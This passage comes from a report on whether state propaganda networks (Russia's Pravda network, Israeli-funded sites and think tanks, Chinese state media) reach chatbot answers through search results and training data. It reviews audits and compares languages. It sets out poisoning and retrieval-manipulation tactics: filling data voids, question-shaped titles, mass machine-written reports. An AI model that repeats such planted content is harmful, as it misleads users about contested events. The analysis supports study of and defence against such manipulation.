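None of these rates says how often an ordinary user receives propaganda. They estimate the chance of a bad answer given that somebody has asked about a planted claim. To get the overall chance, one has to multiply by how often people ask such questions:

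$$P(\text{bad answer}) = P(\text{question about a planted claim}) \times P(\text{bad answer} \mid \text{such a question})$$

If one question in a thousand concerned a planted claim and chatbots got a third of them wrong, one answer in 3,000 would be wrong for this reason. Only the companies know the real frequency. Google objected to the NPR test, calling its questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. But the number of questions about a rumour changes over time. When a false video about a candidate reaches hundreds of thousands of people in a day, many of them may ask a chatbot about it, and those who believed it may well ask a leading question.

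A voter who distrusts chatbots will probably search the web instead, so comparing chatbots with search engines is more useful than the percentage alone. NPR ran its questions through four search engines and counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots did better than the search engines by this measure. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories for which they appeared.

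### The case that planting works

In *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), NewsGuard argues that chatbots handle famous events well but have trouble with obscure stories, which propagandists can produce themselves. This argument does not depend on the exact rate at which chatbots repeat planted claims. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. But Meta's chatbot and You.com both reported the death of a Danish F-16 pilot who never existed.

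On this view, a chatbot can repeat a claim because of a data void and still have been manipulated. If someone invents a story and publishes it on dozens of sites, and a chatbot repeats it, the lack of other coverage explains why the attack worked.

Sadeghi also defends NewsGuard's prompts. Its analysts write them as a particular kind of user would, such as a voter looking for information or a worried parent, and trace the sources behind the answers. Real users do bring false beliefs to chatbots, so leaving out leading questions would make the chatbots look safer than they are. This is a good defence of leading prompts, but it works less well for malicious ones, because a person who asks for a fake news report already knows what it will say, although others may read it.

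In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated false Russian claims, citing other propaganda sites instead. Sadeghi concludes that once a story has saturated the web, blocking individual sites won't help much.

However, the May result casts doubt on the claim that the Pravda network in particular has infected chatbots. The network only republishes other people's stories, so if chatbots repeat them without its pages, those pages may not have been necessary. The 33.5% figure measures how often chatbots repeated stories that the network had carried, whether or not the network was the cause.

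### The case that chatbots reflect gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming had worked, and millions of articles had changed how chatbots talk about the war, chatbots should link to the Pravda network in answers to many kinds of questions. They found no such links in 96 answers about well-known claims. All the links they found were in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or to questions about details that reputable outlets hadn't covered. They argue that chatbots cite poor sources when they can't find good ones, and that a network trying to exploit these gaps would choose obscure topics instead of copying everything.

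Other audits offer some support for this. ISD found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers, but it asked about broad, heavily reported topics. NPR found that AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, as would be expected if chatbots mostly pass on search results.

Exaggerating the threat can also do harm. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin contractors use reports of their influence to justify their budgets, and that alarm about disinformation can make people trust accurate news less. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), in an article on whether the worry is a moral panic, adds that any groomed behaviour may not last as developers update their models.

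This argument is persuasive against the idea that the Pravda network has tilted answers about the war in general, but much less so against planting through live search. Anyone who publishes an invented story expects it to surface when people ask about that story, not when they ask whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Both explanations therefore predict links in answers to obscure questions, so finding them there doesn't show which is right.

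NPR cites a finding by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The scarcity of reliable sources is a gap in coverage, but propagandists can add to the number of questionable ones.

Part of the dispute is over the word "grooming", which depends on the publisher's intent, while an audit records only what chatbots answered. NewsGuard therefore went too far when it said its audit had "confirmed" a deliberate strategy. The subtitle of the Alyukov paper also overstates its case by attributing the links to gaps, "not manipulation", though the paper itself is more careful and concedes that a campaign could target particular gaps. Ridl seems right that the two sets of findings are compatible.

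### A company with a product and a study with 13 questions

NewsGuard has a financial interest in the subject because it sells AI companies a service, FAILSafe, that they need more when chatbots perform worse. FAILSafe supplies debunks of false claims and tracks the sites that spread them. NewsGuard advertises itself to AI companies as "the domain experts in data reliability for controversial news topics". Sadeghi's article recommends tailored solutions for AI developers and then introduces FAILSafe.

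That is a good reason to check the results, though it isn't evidence that they are wrong, and NewsGuard has made checking them hard. Its critics wrote in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* that it did not release its prompts and refused to share them with journalists. They also think the design probably inflated the rate. According to flyingpenguin's polemical blog post *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper *NZZ* that it had written prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in them.

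Keeping some prompts private is reasonable because companies may fix only the published questions. After NPR showed Microsoft which queries had failed, those queries stopped producing AI summaries. Google said it had also updated some of its responses. But NewsGuard could release old prompts once it had finished with them, or show them to outside researchers in confidence. The round with NPR was an improvement because a news organisation did the scoring and published its rules.

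Alyukov and colleagues published all their prompts and had no funding, but their study is small, and they call it preliminary. The 416 answers come from 13 questions, and repeating a question eight times adds less information than asking eight different ones. For example, Copilot linked to a Pravda site in all eight runs of three questions and in none of the runs of nine others. The statistical analysis has 416 observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The most important comparison, between well-known and specific claims, uses three questions of one kind and five of the other.

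They also ran the test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. By then, developers had had time to react and NewsGuard's debunks were online, so the 5% rate they found in April doesn't prove that NewsGuard's 33% rate in March was wrong.

Results can also differ between versions of the same product. In a side test in the UK, 6% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 10% of Grok-3's supported disinformation, while none of ChatGPT-4o mini's or Grok-2's did.

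### What would count as evidence of grooming?

Three kinds of evidence would help, and the five audits supply little of any of them.

An auditor could test whether planting a false story changes a chatbot's answers by asking the same questions before and after the story spreads. NewsGuard's repeated audits don't do this, because they generally use new claims. The best example of such a change, from outside the five audits, is the false accusation against James Talarico, which chatbots could hardly have repeated before the video existed.

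Chatbots sometimes agree with false claims that nobody has planted. To measure how often, an auditor could invent control stories as plausible as the planted ones, leave them unpublished and ask about them in the same words. If a chatbot accepted 20% of the control stories and 33% of the planted ones, planting could account for only the difference of 13 percentage points. None of the five audits appears to have included such a control, which matters most for leading prompts because they encourage agreement.

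Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots were not simply making things up, because they found no invented web addresses and several chatbots gave the same false answers. But the questions called for a yes or no, and two chatbots can easily both say yes by mistake. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. Its errors may have come from something other than the network's pages, such as other websites, the training data or a tendency to agree.

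If a model repeats a planted story with live search turned off, it probably learned the story in training or is guessing, and a control claim would help distinguish the two. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as an ordinary user would, so they can't tell whether a repeated claim came from training or from search. DFRLab's test of Llama 3.1 comes closer to showing that a model learned planted material in training, since the model reproduced an RT article from memory. But that article wasn't from the Pravda network, and RT may have written it only for human readers.

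Miller attributes the Demos results to live search. The flyingpenguin post objects that the researchers never ruled out the possibility that the models were recalling their training data. The objection has some merit for answers without sources, but the Demos team also counted 437 different links to the foundation's material across a group of connected sites. Those links are the best evidence in any of the five audits that one operation's pages were reaching the models.

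Miller also reports that 98% of the operation's pages Demos examined allowed AI crawlers to take unlimited text, and presents this as a sign that the operators had set the pages up for machines. But flyingpenguin found the same setting on Demos's page for the report and on the Euronews article about it. A standard WordPress plugin adds the setting automatically.

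## Are speakers of smaller languages more exposed?

When researchers compared 18,263 chatbot answers about Latvia's 2026 election, the answers in Latvian were the least likely to cite sources tied to a hostile state, and those in Russian were by far the most likely. There are still good reasons to expect planted propaganda to work better in low-resource languages, which have little text online and so little in the training data.

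### Why a small language might be easier to flood

Suppose a propaganda network produces 10,000 articles about Maren Holt's alleged foreign loan, machine-translates them, and gets all of them into a model's training data in both a large language and a small one. All figures in this table are invented.

| | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the training data | 200 million | 2 million |
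| Planted articles as a share of these | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Genuine articles about Holt | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Planted articles as a share of everything about Holt | 9% | 91% |

The story about the loan makes up most of the model's material on Holt in the small language, but it is a fringe story in the large one. Translating it cost the network almost nothing.

This matters only if a planted claim's effect depends on how much other text there is on its subject. If the effect depends only on the number of planted documents, as Souly and colleagues found for gibberish, the two languages are equally exposed.

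The example also assumes that what a model learns in one language doesn't affect its answers in another, which is only partly true. When Waight and colleagues trained a model on Chinese state news, its answers became more favorable to China in English too, though less so than in Chinese. Genuine English articles about Holt might therefore offset some of the effect of the planted ones in the small language. Some planted text also never reaches a model, because a pipeline like Olmo 3's discards everything that isn't in English.

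The weakest assumption is that the small language has few articles about Holt. A language with little text overall can still have plenty about its own politics. If Holt is finance minister of the country where people speak it, local journalists have probably written more about her than the rest of the world has.

Speakers of smaller languages may also be more exposed through live search, because a chatbot retrieves only a handful of pages and a data void is more likely in languages where few reliable outlets publish.

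Defences may also be weaker. By Carlini's estimates, an attacker could have got false text into nearly four times as large a share of articles in the worst-protected Wikipedia edition as in the English one. Developers probably also do less post-training in small languages, and Waight's results suggest this would leave more propaganda in place. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes a way to check whether chatbots moderate election questions consistently, using 100 prompts in English and nine other European languages. All nine, which include Romanian and Greek, have millions of speakers.

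### The Latvian election

Latvia is a good place to test the argument, because Latvian is a small language and many voters there speak Russian. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) studied the parliamentary election of 3 October for the NATO-accredited Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. They tested Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews.

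Propastop, an Estonian volunteer group that tracks propaganda, describes the study in more detail in *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026). The researchers asked 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English over ten weeks before and after the vote. Some questions were about voting procedures and candidates, others about history, minority rights and security. The total number of answers works out to about 28 per question from each assistant in each language.

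| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |

Answers in Russian used these sources more often than answers in Latvian did on 52 of the 54 questions, so a few unusual questions can't explain the gap.

Nearly half of the Russian-language answers in the wider count cited only sources that the researchers classed as state-influenced rather than state-owned. That classification involves judgement. The most cited source, for example, was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet operating in Latvia, which the researchers assessed as following Kremlin narratives. Counting only state-owned sources avoids this judgement, and the Russian rate is then almost 13 times the Latvian rate, compared with almost nine times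 in the wider count.

The percentages are shares of answers, not of sources. If an answer cites $n$ pages, and each has a probability $q$ of coming from a hostile source, the chance that the answer contains at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each answer cited five pages (an invented number), the Russian figure of 34.6% would mean that about 8% of the cited pages were hostile, and the Latvian figure would mean 0.8%. An assistant that cited ten pages of the same quality per answer in Russian would score 57%.

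This makes it harder to compare the assistants. Propastop's rates in Russian were 57.5% for Gemini, 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google's AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI's search. Some of that spread could come from how many pages each one cites. But for state-owned sources alone, the highest rate was nearly ten times the lowest, which is hard to explain by the number of pages cited. All four assistants draw on the same web, so the companies' decisions about search must matter a good deal.

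### Planted or just published?

The title of the NATO study refers to LLM grooming, but its results point mostly to institutions that operate openly. Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik, state foundations and other such institutions were cited much more often than the Pravda network, which made up only 1% of the citations to hostile sources.

Exposure also did not rise before the vote, as it might have if someone had launched a campaign to influence it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve pages, not from coordinated interference. The flat trend is weaker evidence than the 1%, since an operation that publishes at a steady rate would also produce one. Claude almost stopped using Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti shortly before the election, which could have hidden a rise elsewhere.

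The answers were mostly accurate on checkable facts. For example, Claude described Latvia's electoral system using material from Russia's Central Election Commission, although Latvian authorities publish the same information. The source was an odd choice, but the answer would not have misinformed a voter.

A more serious problem is that the assistants rarely told users when they were citing hostile state media. Only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used outlets identified them as such. These sources appeared most often in answers about history, language policy and minority rights, where their slant would matter. They appeared in 80% of answers to the question of whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers.

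These subjects are well documented, which counts against the theory in *LLMs grooming or data voids* that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites when they lack better sources. A narrower version of the theory may still hold. Journalists and officials have written a great deal about Latvian language policy, but presumably much of it is in Latvian. An assistant that searches mainly for Russian-language pages could miss those sources and find few good ones.

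### Who publishes in the language

The same NATO centre ran a similar study of Sweden's 2026 election, with 13,476 answers in five languages. Hostile-state sources appeared in 20.9% of the Russian-language answers and 0.1% of the Swedish ones. The rates for Arabic and Somali were below 1%.

Somali is the most informative of these languages because it has far less text online than Swedish or Russian. If scarcity alone raised exposure, the assistants should have done badly in Somali, but they did not. Perhaps Russian outlets publish hardly anything in Somali about Swedish politics, so the assistants used Swedish or English pages instead.

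In both elections, exposure depended much more on who publishes in a language than on its size. Russian has an enormous amount of text online, but the Russian state controls many of the outlets that report on politics in it. The 37-country comparison by Waight and colleagues also fits this pattern. Countries like Estonia and Norway have small languages and a free press, and models were not generally more flattering about them in the national language than in English.

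Ordinary search engines show a similar pattern. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) took 20 pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions are ruining Europe's economy, and wrote one loaded and one neutral search query for each. Software ran the queries in nine languages on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo over two days in January 2024. Trained coders then judged whether each of 2,183 documents sampled from the results supported the narrative.

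| Language | Documents supporting the narrative |
|---|---|
| Russian | 36% |
| German | 21% |
| English | 20% |
| Arabic | 18% |
| Portuguese | 17% |
| Ukrainian | 15% |
| Spanish | 14% |
| Polish | 10% |
| Hindi | 8% |

The Russian figure is the share of documents that support a claim, while Latvia's 34.6% is the share of answers that cite a type of source, so their similarity is a coincidence. The order of the languages is more useful, since Polish and Ukrainian both had lower rates than English, and the Ukrainian rate was less than half the Russian one. The sample has only about 250 documents per language, and the coders' agreement was moderate, so gaps of a few points mean little. None of the nine is a really small language.

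Among large languages with many independent outlets, the choice of language seems to make little difference to exposure. In the ISD audit, Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-attributed sources in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. The Russian sources in the Spanish and Italian answers were mostly in English. Chatbots evidently draw on sources in languages other than that of the question, and whether this helps or harms speakers of a small language could depend on the quality of the English pages.

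### Where a small language did have a gap

The best example in favour of the scarcity argument comes from Denmark. Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025) reports how four Nordic fact-checking organisations tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on 12 Russian narratives in April 2025, in Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish. To test the story of the invented Danish F-16 pilot, they asked whether a Dane had died in the attack on an aviation school in Kryvyi Rih. In Danish, Copilot answered yes and cited only the Pravda network's Danish site, although Denmark's defence minister had publicly denied the story three months earlier.

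Copilot also answered yes in Swedish, where it cited a Romanian news site that had relied on unconfirmed reports. A page in Danish may have been enough to make Copilot repeat the false claim, but the story had spread far enough that the page may not have been necessary.

The fact-checkers also asked ChatGPT why a child had walked from Finland to Russia, a real event. It cited Pravda sites in its Danish, Finnish and Norwegian answers but not in Swedish, and its Norwegian sources included the network's Estonian edition. At first its account matched Finnish news reports. When the fact-checkers repeated the question in Danish in May, the answer was closer to the Russian version, in which the boy was unhappy with living conditions in Finland.

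But the chatbots usually recognised the narratives as propaganda. Källkritikbyrån and its partners saw fewer false claims and Pravda links than NewsGuard had reported in English. Sophia Freuden of the American Sunlight Project told them she expected more Pravda content in English answers, because English is the network's most common language. NewsGuard had argued that chatbots rely on propaganda in languages where state media dominate and independent outlets are few, conditions that don't hold in the Nordic countries.

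Latvian answers have not always been as clean as the NATO study might suggest. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) put four questions to the free versions of five chatbots in Latvian and Russian. Most of the Kremlin sources were in the Russian answers, but Grok and Claude cited Pravda articles in Latvian, and ChatGPT cited the sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice. Gemini cited no Kremlin sources in either language, yet a year later it had the highest Russian-language rate in the NATO study. Four questions are too few to rank the chatbots, and any such ranking seems to go out of date quickly.

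### The Pravda network's local editions

The network puts more effort into some small countries than others. Its Estonian branch published 1,799 articles in three months of 2026, according to a Propastop analysis cited by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI, 2026). That is about 20 articles a day, compared with an average of almost 200 a day for each of the network's 88 sites.

The difference might reflect political interest, or just how much Russian material happens to mention each country. Even a low output could matter in a language where few other people write about a subject.

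A site aimed at a small country does not necessarily affect speakers of its national language. GDI describes the Estonian branch as a channel into Estonia's Russian-language information space, so the people most exposed there may be the Russian-speaking minority, whose language is one of the most widely used on the web.

### What the models have already learned

The citations in these audits show what chatbots found through live search, not what the models learned in training.

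According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models in 2026 with 75 questions on 14 propaganda narratives, using neutral, biased and manipulative wordings. The questions were in English, Estonian and Russian, and the models had no web search, according to AI Directory's *Estonia benchmark ranks AI models resisting Russian propaganda*. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the model repeated Russian talking points, and experts at Propastop validated the scoring.

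Many models resist Russian propaganda much less in Russian than in English. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash among those with significantly lower scores in Russian. Claude models ranked highest, which may partly reflect bias because the judge was also a Claude model, but that wouldn't explain why Gemini did worse in Russian than in English.

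So the weakness in Russian is in the models' weights as well as in search results. The test can't show what caused it. The models may have learned from Russian state media, or their developers may have done less safety training in Russian.

*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports a smaller comparison of answers in English, Ukrainian and Russian to seven questions about the war. DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion, in two of its seven Russian answers (29%). ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok never endorsed propaganda outright, though they sometimes treated established facts as matters of opinion.

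Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers, and in Ukrainian it mostly either refused to answer or gave pro-Kremlin answers (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*). This result doesn't require planted data. Samokhodskyi recorded Alice writing a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre and then replacing it with a refusal, which looks like censorship built into the product.

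Models made for a country's own language may not protect it from propaganda, though some countries hope they will. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's open model Gemma 3 and three versions of it that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. They asked each model about ten wartime narratives, including the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people". When they asked in Russian, a Ukrainian-oriented version resisted the narratives least, and the Russian-oriented version rejected them most strongly.

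The researchers attribute this to the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the format of the questions. Training a model to answer well in Ukrainian may do little for its answers in Russian. Many Ukrainians use both languages, so a developer who tested such a model only in Ukrainian could miss problems these users would encounter in Russian.

### Languages the audits leave out

The audits cover small languages with a fairly free press, such as Latvian and Danish, and a large language in which one state controls much of the news. They don't include a small language in which state-aligned outlets dominate, so they can't show whether speakers of smaller languages are more exposed when the press is already weak. Waight and colleagues did test Tajik and Turkmen, but they looked for flattering answers about the speakers' own governments, not for claims planted by a foreign state.

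The best-known audits of planted claims are even narrower, with questions only in the largest languages of western Europe. None of the audits of Russian material described here included questions in Serbian, Macedonian, Georgian, Armenian or Kazakh, and the only sub-Saharan African language in any of them was Somali.

Propagandists have shown interest in some of these places. The Serbian-language Pravda site was the busiest in the American Sunlight Project's sample, and Källkritikbyrån notes that new sites in the network appeared before Georgia's 2024 parliamentary elections. The Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor whose files leaked in 2026, planned a full copy of Wikipedia for Armenia. To test the scarcity argument properly, an auditor could start by asking chatbots about Armenian politics in Armenian, Russian and English.

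## Which other governments try to shape chatbot answers?

Israel is the best-documented case outside Russia. In 2025 it hired an American firm to build websites meant to influence chatbots, and in 2026 a second firm published many research-style reports that seem to have the same purpose. Both firms had to file disclosures with the US Justice Department, and these provide some of the best evidence. For other governments, the evidence mostly concerns what they publish, not whether they want chatbots to use it.

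| State and operation | Intent to reach chatbots | Activity | Effect on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Clock Tower X | Strong (written into the contract) | At least 11 websites | Some chatbots cited the sites, but tests disagree |
| Israel: Hanover Institute | Fairly strong (its makers sell this service) | 124 reports in nine days | Tests disagree |
| China: scripted news | Not shown | Hundreds of thousands of articles | Probably tilts models |
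| Qatar: Al Jazeera | Not shown | A global news network | Among the top sources on Gaza |
| United States: Pentagon-linked sites | Not shown | News-style sites in several languages | Unknown |

### A contract for "GPT framing"

Clock Tower X belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. In September 2025 it registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a US law that requires people who do political work for foreign governments to disclose their contracts. According to Sludge (2025), the advertising group Havas had hired it on Israel's behalf for $6 million through the end of 2025.

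The contract calls for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". This clumsy wording is much more direct evidence of intent than anything public about the Pravda network. The GPT work was a small part of a larger job. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) lists the other terms, including 50 million views a month for paid media and a quota of at least 80% of content for young audiences on TikTok, YouTube and similar outlets.

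Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how the team built the first nine sites. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, made an imitation AI platform and tested whether it pulled in text from the sites. The platform was most likely to pick up text with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, says nobody can persuade an AI system directly and the work only makes facts "eligible" for retrieval.

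The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports at least 11 sites, each with its own identity. Justorium covers law, Econora covers economic cooperation, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. New material comes out steadily, and the U.S. Department of Justice's register shows 16 filings of it in July 2026 alone.

Israel is probably paying far less than $46.5 million to influence chatbots. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) gives that figure for the contract, and other outlets have repeated it as the price of influencing chatbots. In a June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, totaling $31.5 million, under "Digital Advertising" and does not mention chatbots. Adding the $6 million from 2025 and a $9 million contract that the Washington Examiner describes gives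 exactly $46.5 million. The figure therefore seems to cover everything the firm does for Israel, including advertising, and the share spent on chatbots isn't public.

Drop Site also argues that the sites are not meant for people, since most average a few hundred visitors a month. But The Intercept (2026) reports that a company called SparkFire uses AI to hold text-message conversations with Americans about Israel, and that its bots often send links to Parscale's sites. The sites are evidently meant for people as well as chatbots, even if few people visit.

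### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank. The Guardian investigated it in August 2026, and *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) sets out the findings. The institute has no apparent legal existence in any country, no address and no named researchers. Its terms of use are governed by the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established", but don't name the state. Between 6 and 14 August it published 124 reports averaging about 4,500 words each, including 73 in two days.

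Piro, a New York media company, registered the site under FARA as material it distributes for the Israeli government. Havas was again the intermediary. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found two invoices in the filings, for $900,000 and $100,000. The larger one includes scriptwriting and social media content, so it may cover work other than the site. If the smaller one paid for the first 124 reports, they cost about $800 each.

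Software probably wrote most of the reports. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) ran 12 reports through an AI-text detector, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but a small staff could not have written 354,000 words in two days.

Almost every title is a question that somebody might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" This is a sensible way to get a page retrieved. Zou and colleagues had more success with planted texts that included the user's question than with texts that gave only the false answer. But Gaza is not a data void, so a Hanover report has to compete with thousands of other pages. It is probably most likely to be retrieved for narrow questions that few other pages address in the same words.

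The reports rely more on framing than on invented facts. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by stating that no court has reached a verdict and that the record holds "zero trials and zero convictions", before turning to the International Criminal Court. The Guardian found the point about missing verdicts in 20 of the 124 reports. Fifty-five label casualty or aid figures "a party to the events", and they apply this label to both Israeli and Palestinian figures. Some reports contradict the Israeli government. One calls the evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents "weak and full of exceptions", although Prime Minister Netanyahu has promoted that explanation.

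Most audits of chatbots would miss this kind of influence because they count false claims. Like the spun summary about the escaped lion, an answer that repeats Hanover's point about verdicts is accurate but can still leave a reader with a slanted picture.

The evidence of intent is less direct than for Clock Tower X. Responsible Statecraft reports that Piro's agreement doesn't explicitly mention influencing AI. But Piro offers on its website to write content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", and its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, had advertised this service on LinkedIn the month before. Res, the company that built and ran the site, also helps clients improve how AI systems present them, according to Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026). Hiring both companies suggests that the site wasn't meant only for human readers.

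### Did chatbots use the material?

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from its sites, but declined to publish any data. Reporters who ran their own tests, including Midlane (2026) in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, got conflicting results.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, April 2026 | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT cited none of the sites |
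| Washington Examiner, 2026 | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cited none of the sites |
| Drop Site News, July 2026 | Clock Tower X | Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot cited sites |
| Politico, August 2026, as reported by Calcalist | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited reports |
| Midlane, August 2026 | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use the reports |

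Both sets of results could be right. The tests used different questions on different days, and a chatbot can search differently each time. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude relies on other companies' systems to search the web, so its results vary. Axios used language from one of the sites in its search, which should have made a citation more likely, and still got none, but one search is weak evidence. Sources also disagree about who ran the positive Hanover test. Calcalist credits Politico, while Midlane credits Piro, which has a commercial interest in a good result.

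Drop Site asked Perplexity whether it would benefit the United States to enhance military cooperation with Israel, and Perplexity replied with one word, "Yes". Its top source was Allyvia, a Clock Tower X site that promotes the alliance. The paid page reached a deployed chatbot, but Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without it. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the question many times with Allyvia excluded from the search.

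Drop Site went further and concluded that tens of millions of Americans are increasingly likely to receive manipulated answers. It supported this partly with the 250-document experiment, which did not test opinions. Responsible Statecraft's summary, that Copilot and Gemini "had been successfully trained" on the sites, is also doubtful, because a citation shows only that a chatbot fetched a page.

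### China, Qatar and the United States

China publishes far more than Israel does, and its state media probably already slants models' answers, but Waight and colleagues describe that influence as unintentional. Calling it a deliberate campaign would require further evidence, such as a contract, a plan, or pages that make sense only if they were written for machines.

Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, probably wasn't built to feed crawlers. DFRLab found its pages in Common Crawl, but Glassbridge publishes articles that Common Crawl's crawler can't read. The operators may have wanted human readers, or impressive numbers to show a client.

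Qatar's case is similar. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News* reports that Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, is one of the two sources that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity use most on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The Free Beacon is a conservative outlet openly hostile to Al Jazeera, so someone with less of a stake would need to repeat its analysis. Even if the ranking is right, a large newsroom that covers Gaza every day would rank highly without any plan to influence chatbots.

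The United States has a more covert operation. Lawfare describes news-style sites with ties to the Pentagon, including Kontur Novosti, which publishes anti-Kremlin coverage in Russian, and GlobalWatch, which covers security in languages such as Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean. The sites appear to share a codebase, as the Pravda sites do. Their languages and subjects suggest they are meant for particular human audiences, such as Ukrainians near the front line, though chatbots could presumably find the pages too.

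Iran spreads false stories that chatbots sometimes repeat, and NPR and NewsGuard included some of them in their test. Models describe India and Türkiye more favourably in the national language than in English. Neither result shows whether a government was targeting chatbots.

Israel is also prominent here partly because of American law. It hired US firms to influence the US public, so the firms had to file their contracts. A government that used its own staff would leave no such record, and the Russian plans to "train" AI platforms became public only through a leak. The absence of filings is therefore poor evidence that other governments aren't trying to shape chatbot answers.

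### Public diplomacy or covert manipulation?

Governments have long argued their case to foreigners. When an embassy publishes its view under its own name and a chatbot attributes the view to the embassy, users can judge it for themselves. This is ordinary public diplomacy, even if embassy staff have optimized the page for search engines.

A covert campaign that came to light in 2024 used a group of websites to attack the idea of a Palestinian state and label American universities "safe" or "unsafe" for Jewish students (Michigan Public, 2024). An Israeli ministry reportedly funded the campaign without disclosing it, though its minister denied this. The campaign targeted people rather than chatbots and seems to have had little success.

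Clock Tower X and Hanover are harder to classify as covert because both disclose their client. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that it hadn't "uncovered" anything, since his filings are public, and denied running a foreign influence campaign. He says his sites correct false Iranian claims and that it is ethical to make accurate information available to AI systems. Rosenberg likewise told Politico that Piro's job was to add verified facts to the debate.

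On its website, Hanover defends its unsigned reports by arguing that findings should be judged by their sources and that the subject attracts harassment. It points out that a notice on every page names the distributor. It also says its funder doesn't choose topics, see drafts or approve conclusions, according to AIthropology Lab (2026), a website about AI. If that is true, Hanover is more independent than a normal advertising contractor.

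These points are reasonable, and they set both operations apart from the Pravda network. But *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (2026), an article in +972 Magazine, reports that Hanover originally claimed on its site to have no external funding. If the Israeli government only wanted to put facts on the record, it could have published them on its own website. An invented institute, or 11 separate brands, is useful mainly because readers and search systems may treat the material as independent. A disclosure at the foot of the page doesn't remove that advantage unless people see it.

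Chatbot users often won't see a notice that a foreign government funded a page, even if nobody tries to hide it. Suppose a foreign government pays for a think tank that praises Maren Holt's budget, and every page ends with a notice naming the government. A 25-word search snippet will probably omit the notice. If the chatbot fetches the whole page, the software may cut off the end or keep only the passages that match the question, and a notice about funding doesn't match a question about a budget. If a developer collects the page for training instead, the extractor may discard the notice along with the menus.

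Drop Site News asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, another Clock Tower X site. It reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. Because the question named the site, the connection should have been easier to notice than in an ordinary question about the war. Perplexity's top source for the question about military cooperation was Allyvia, and a user would have had to open it and scroll to the bottom to learn who had paid for it.

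## What do companies, campaigners and activists do?

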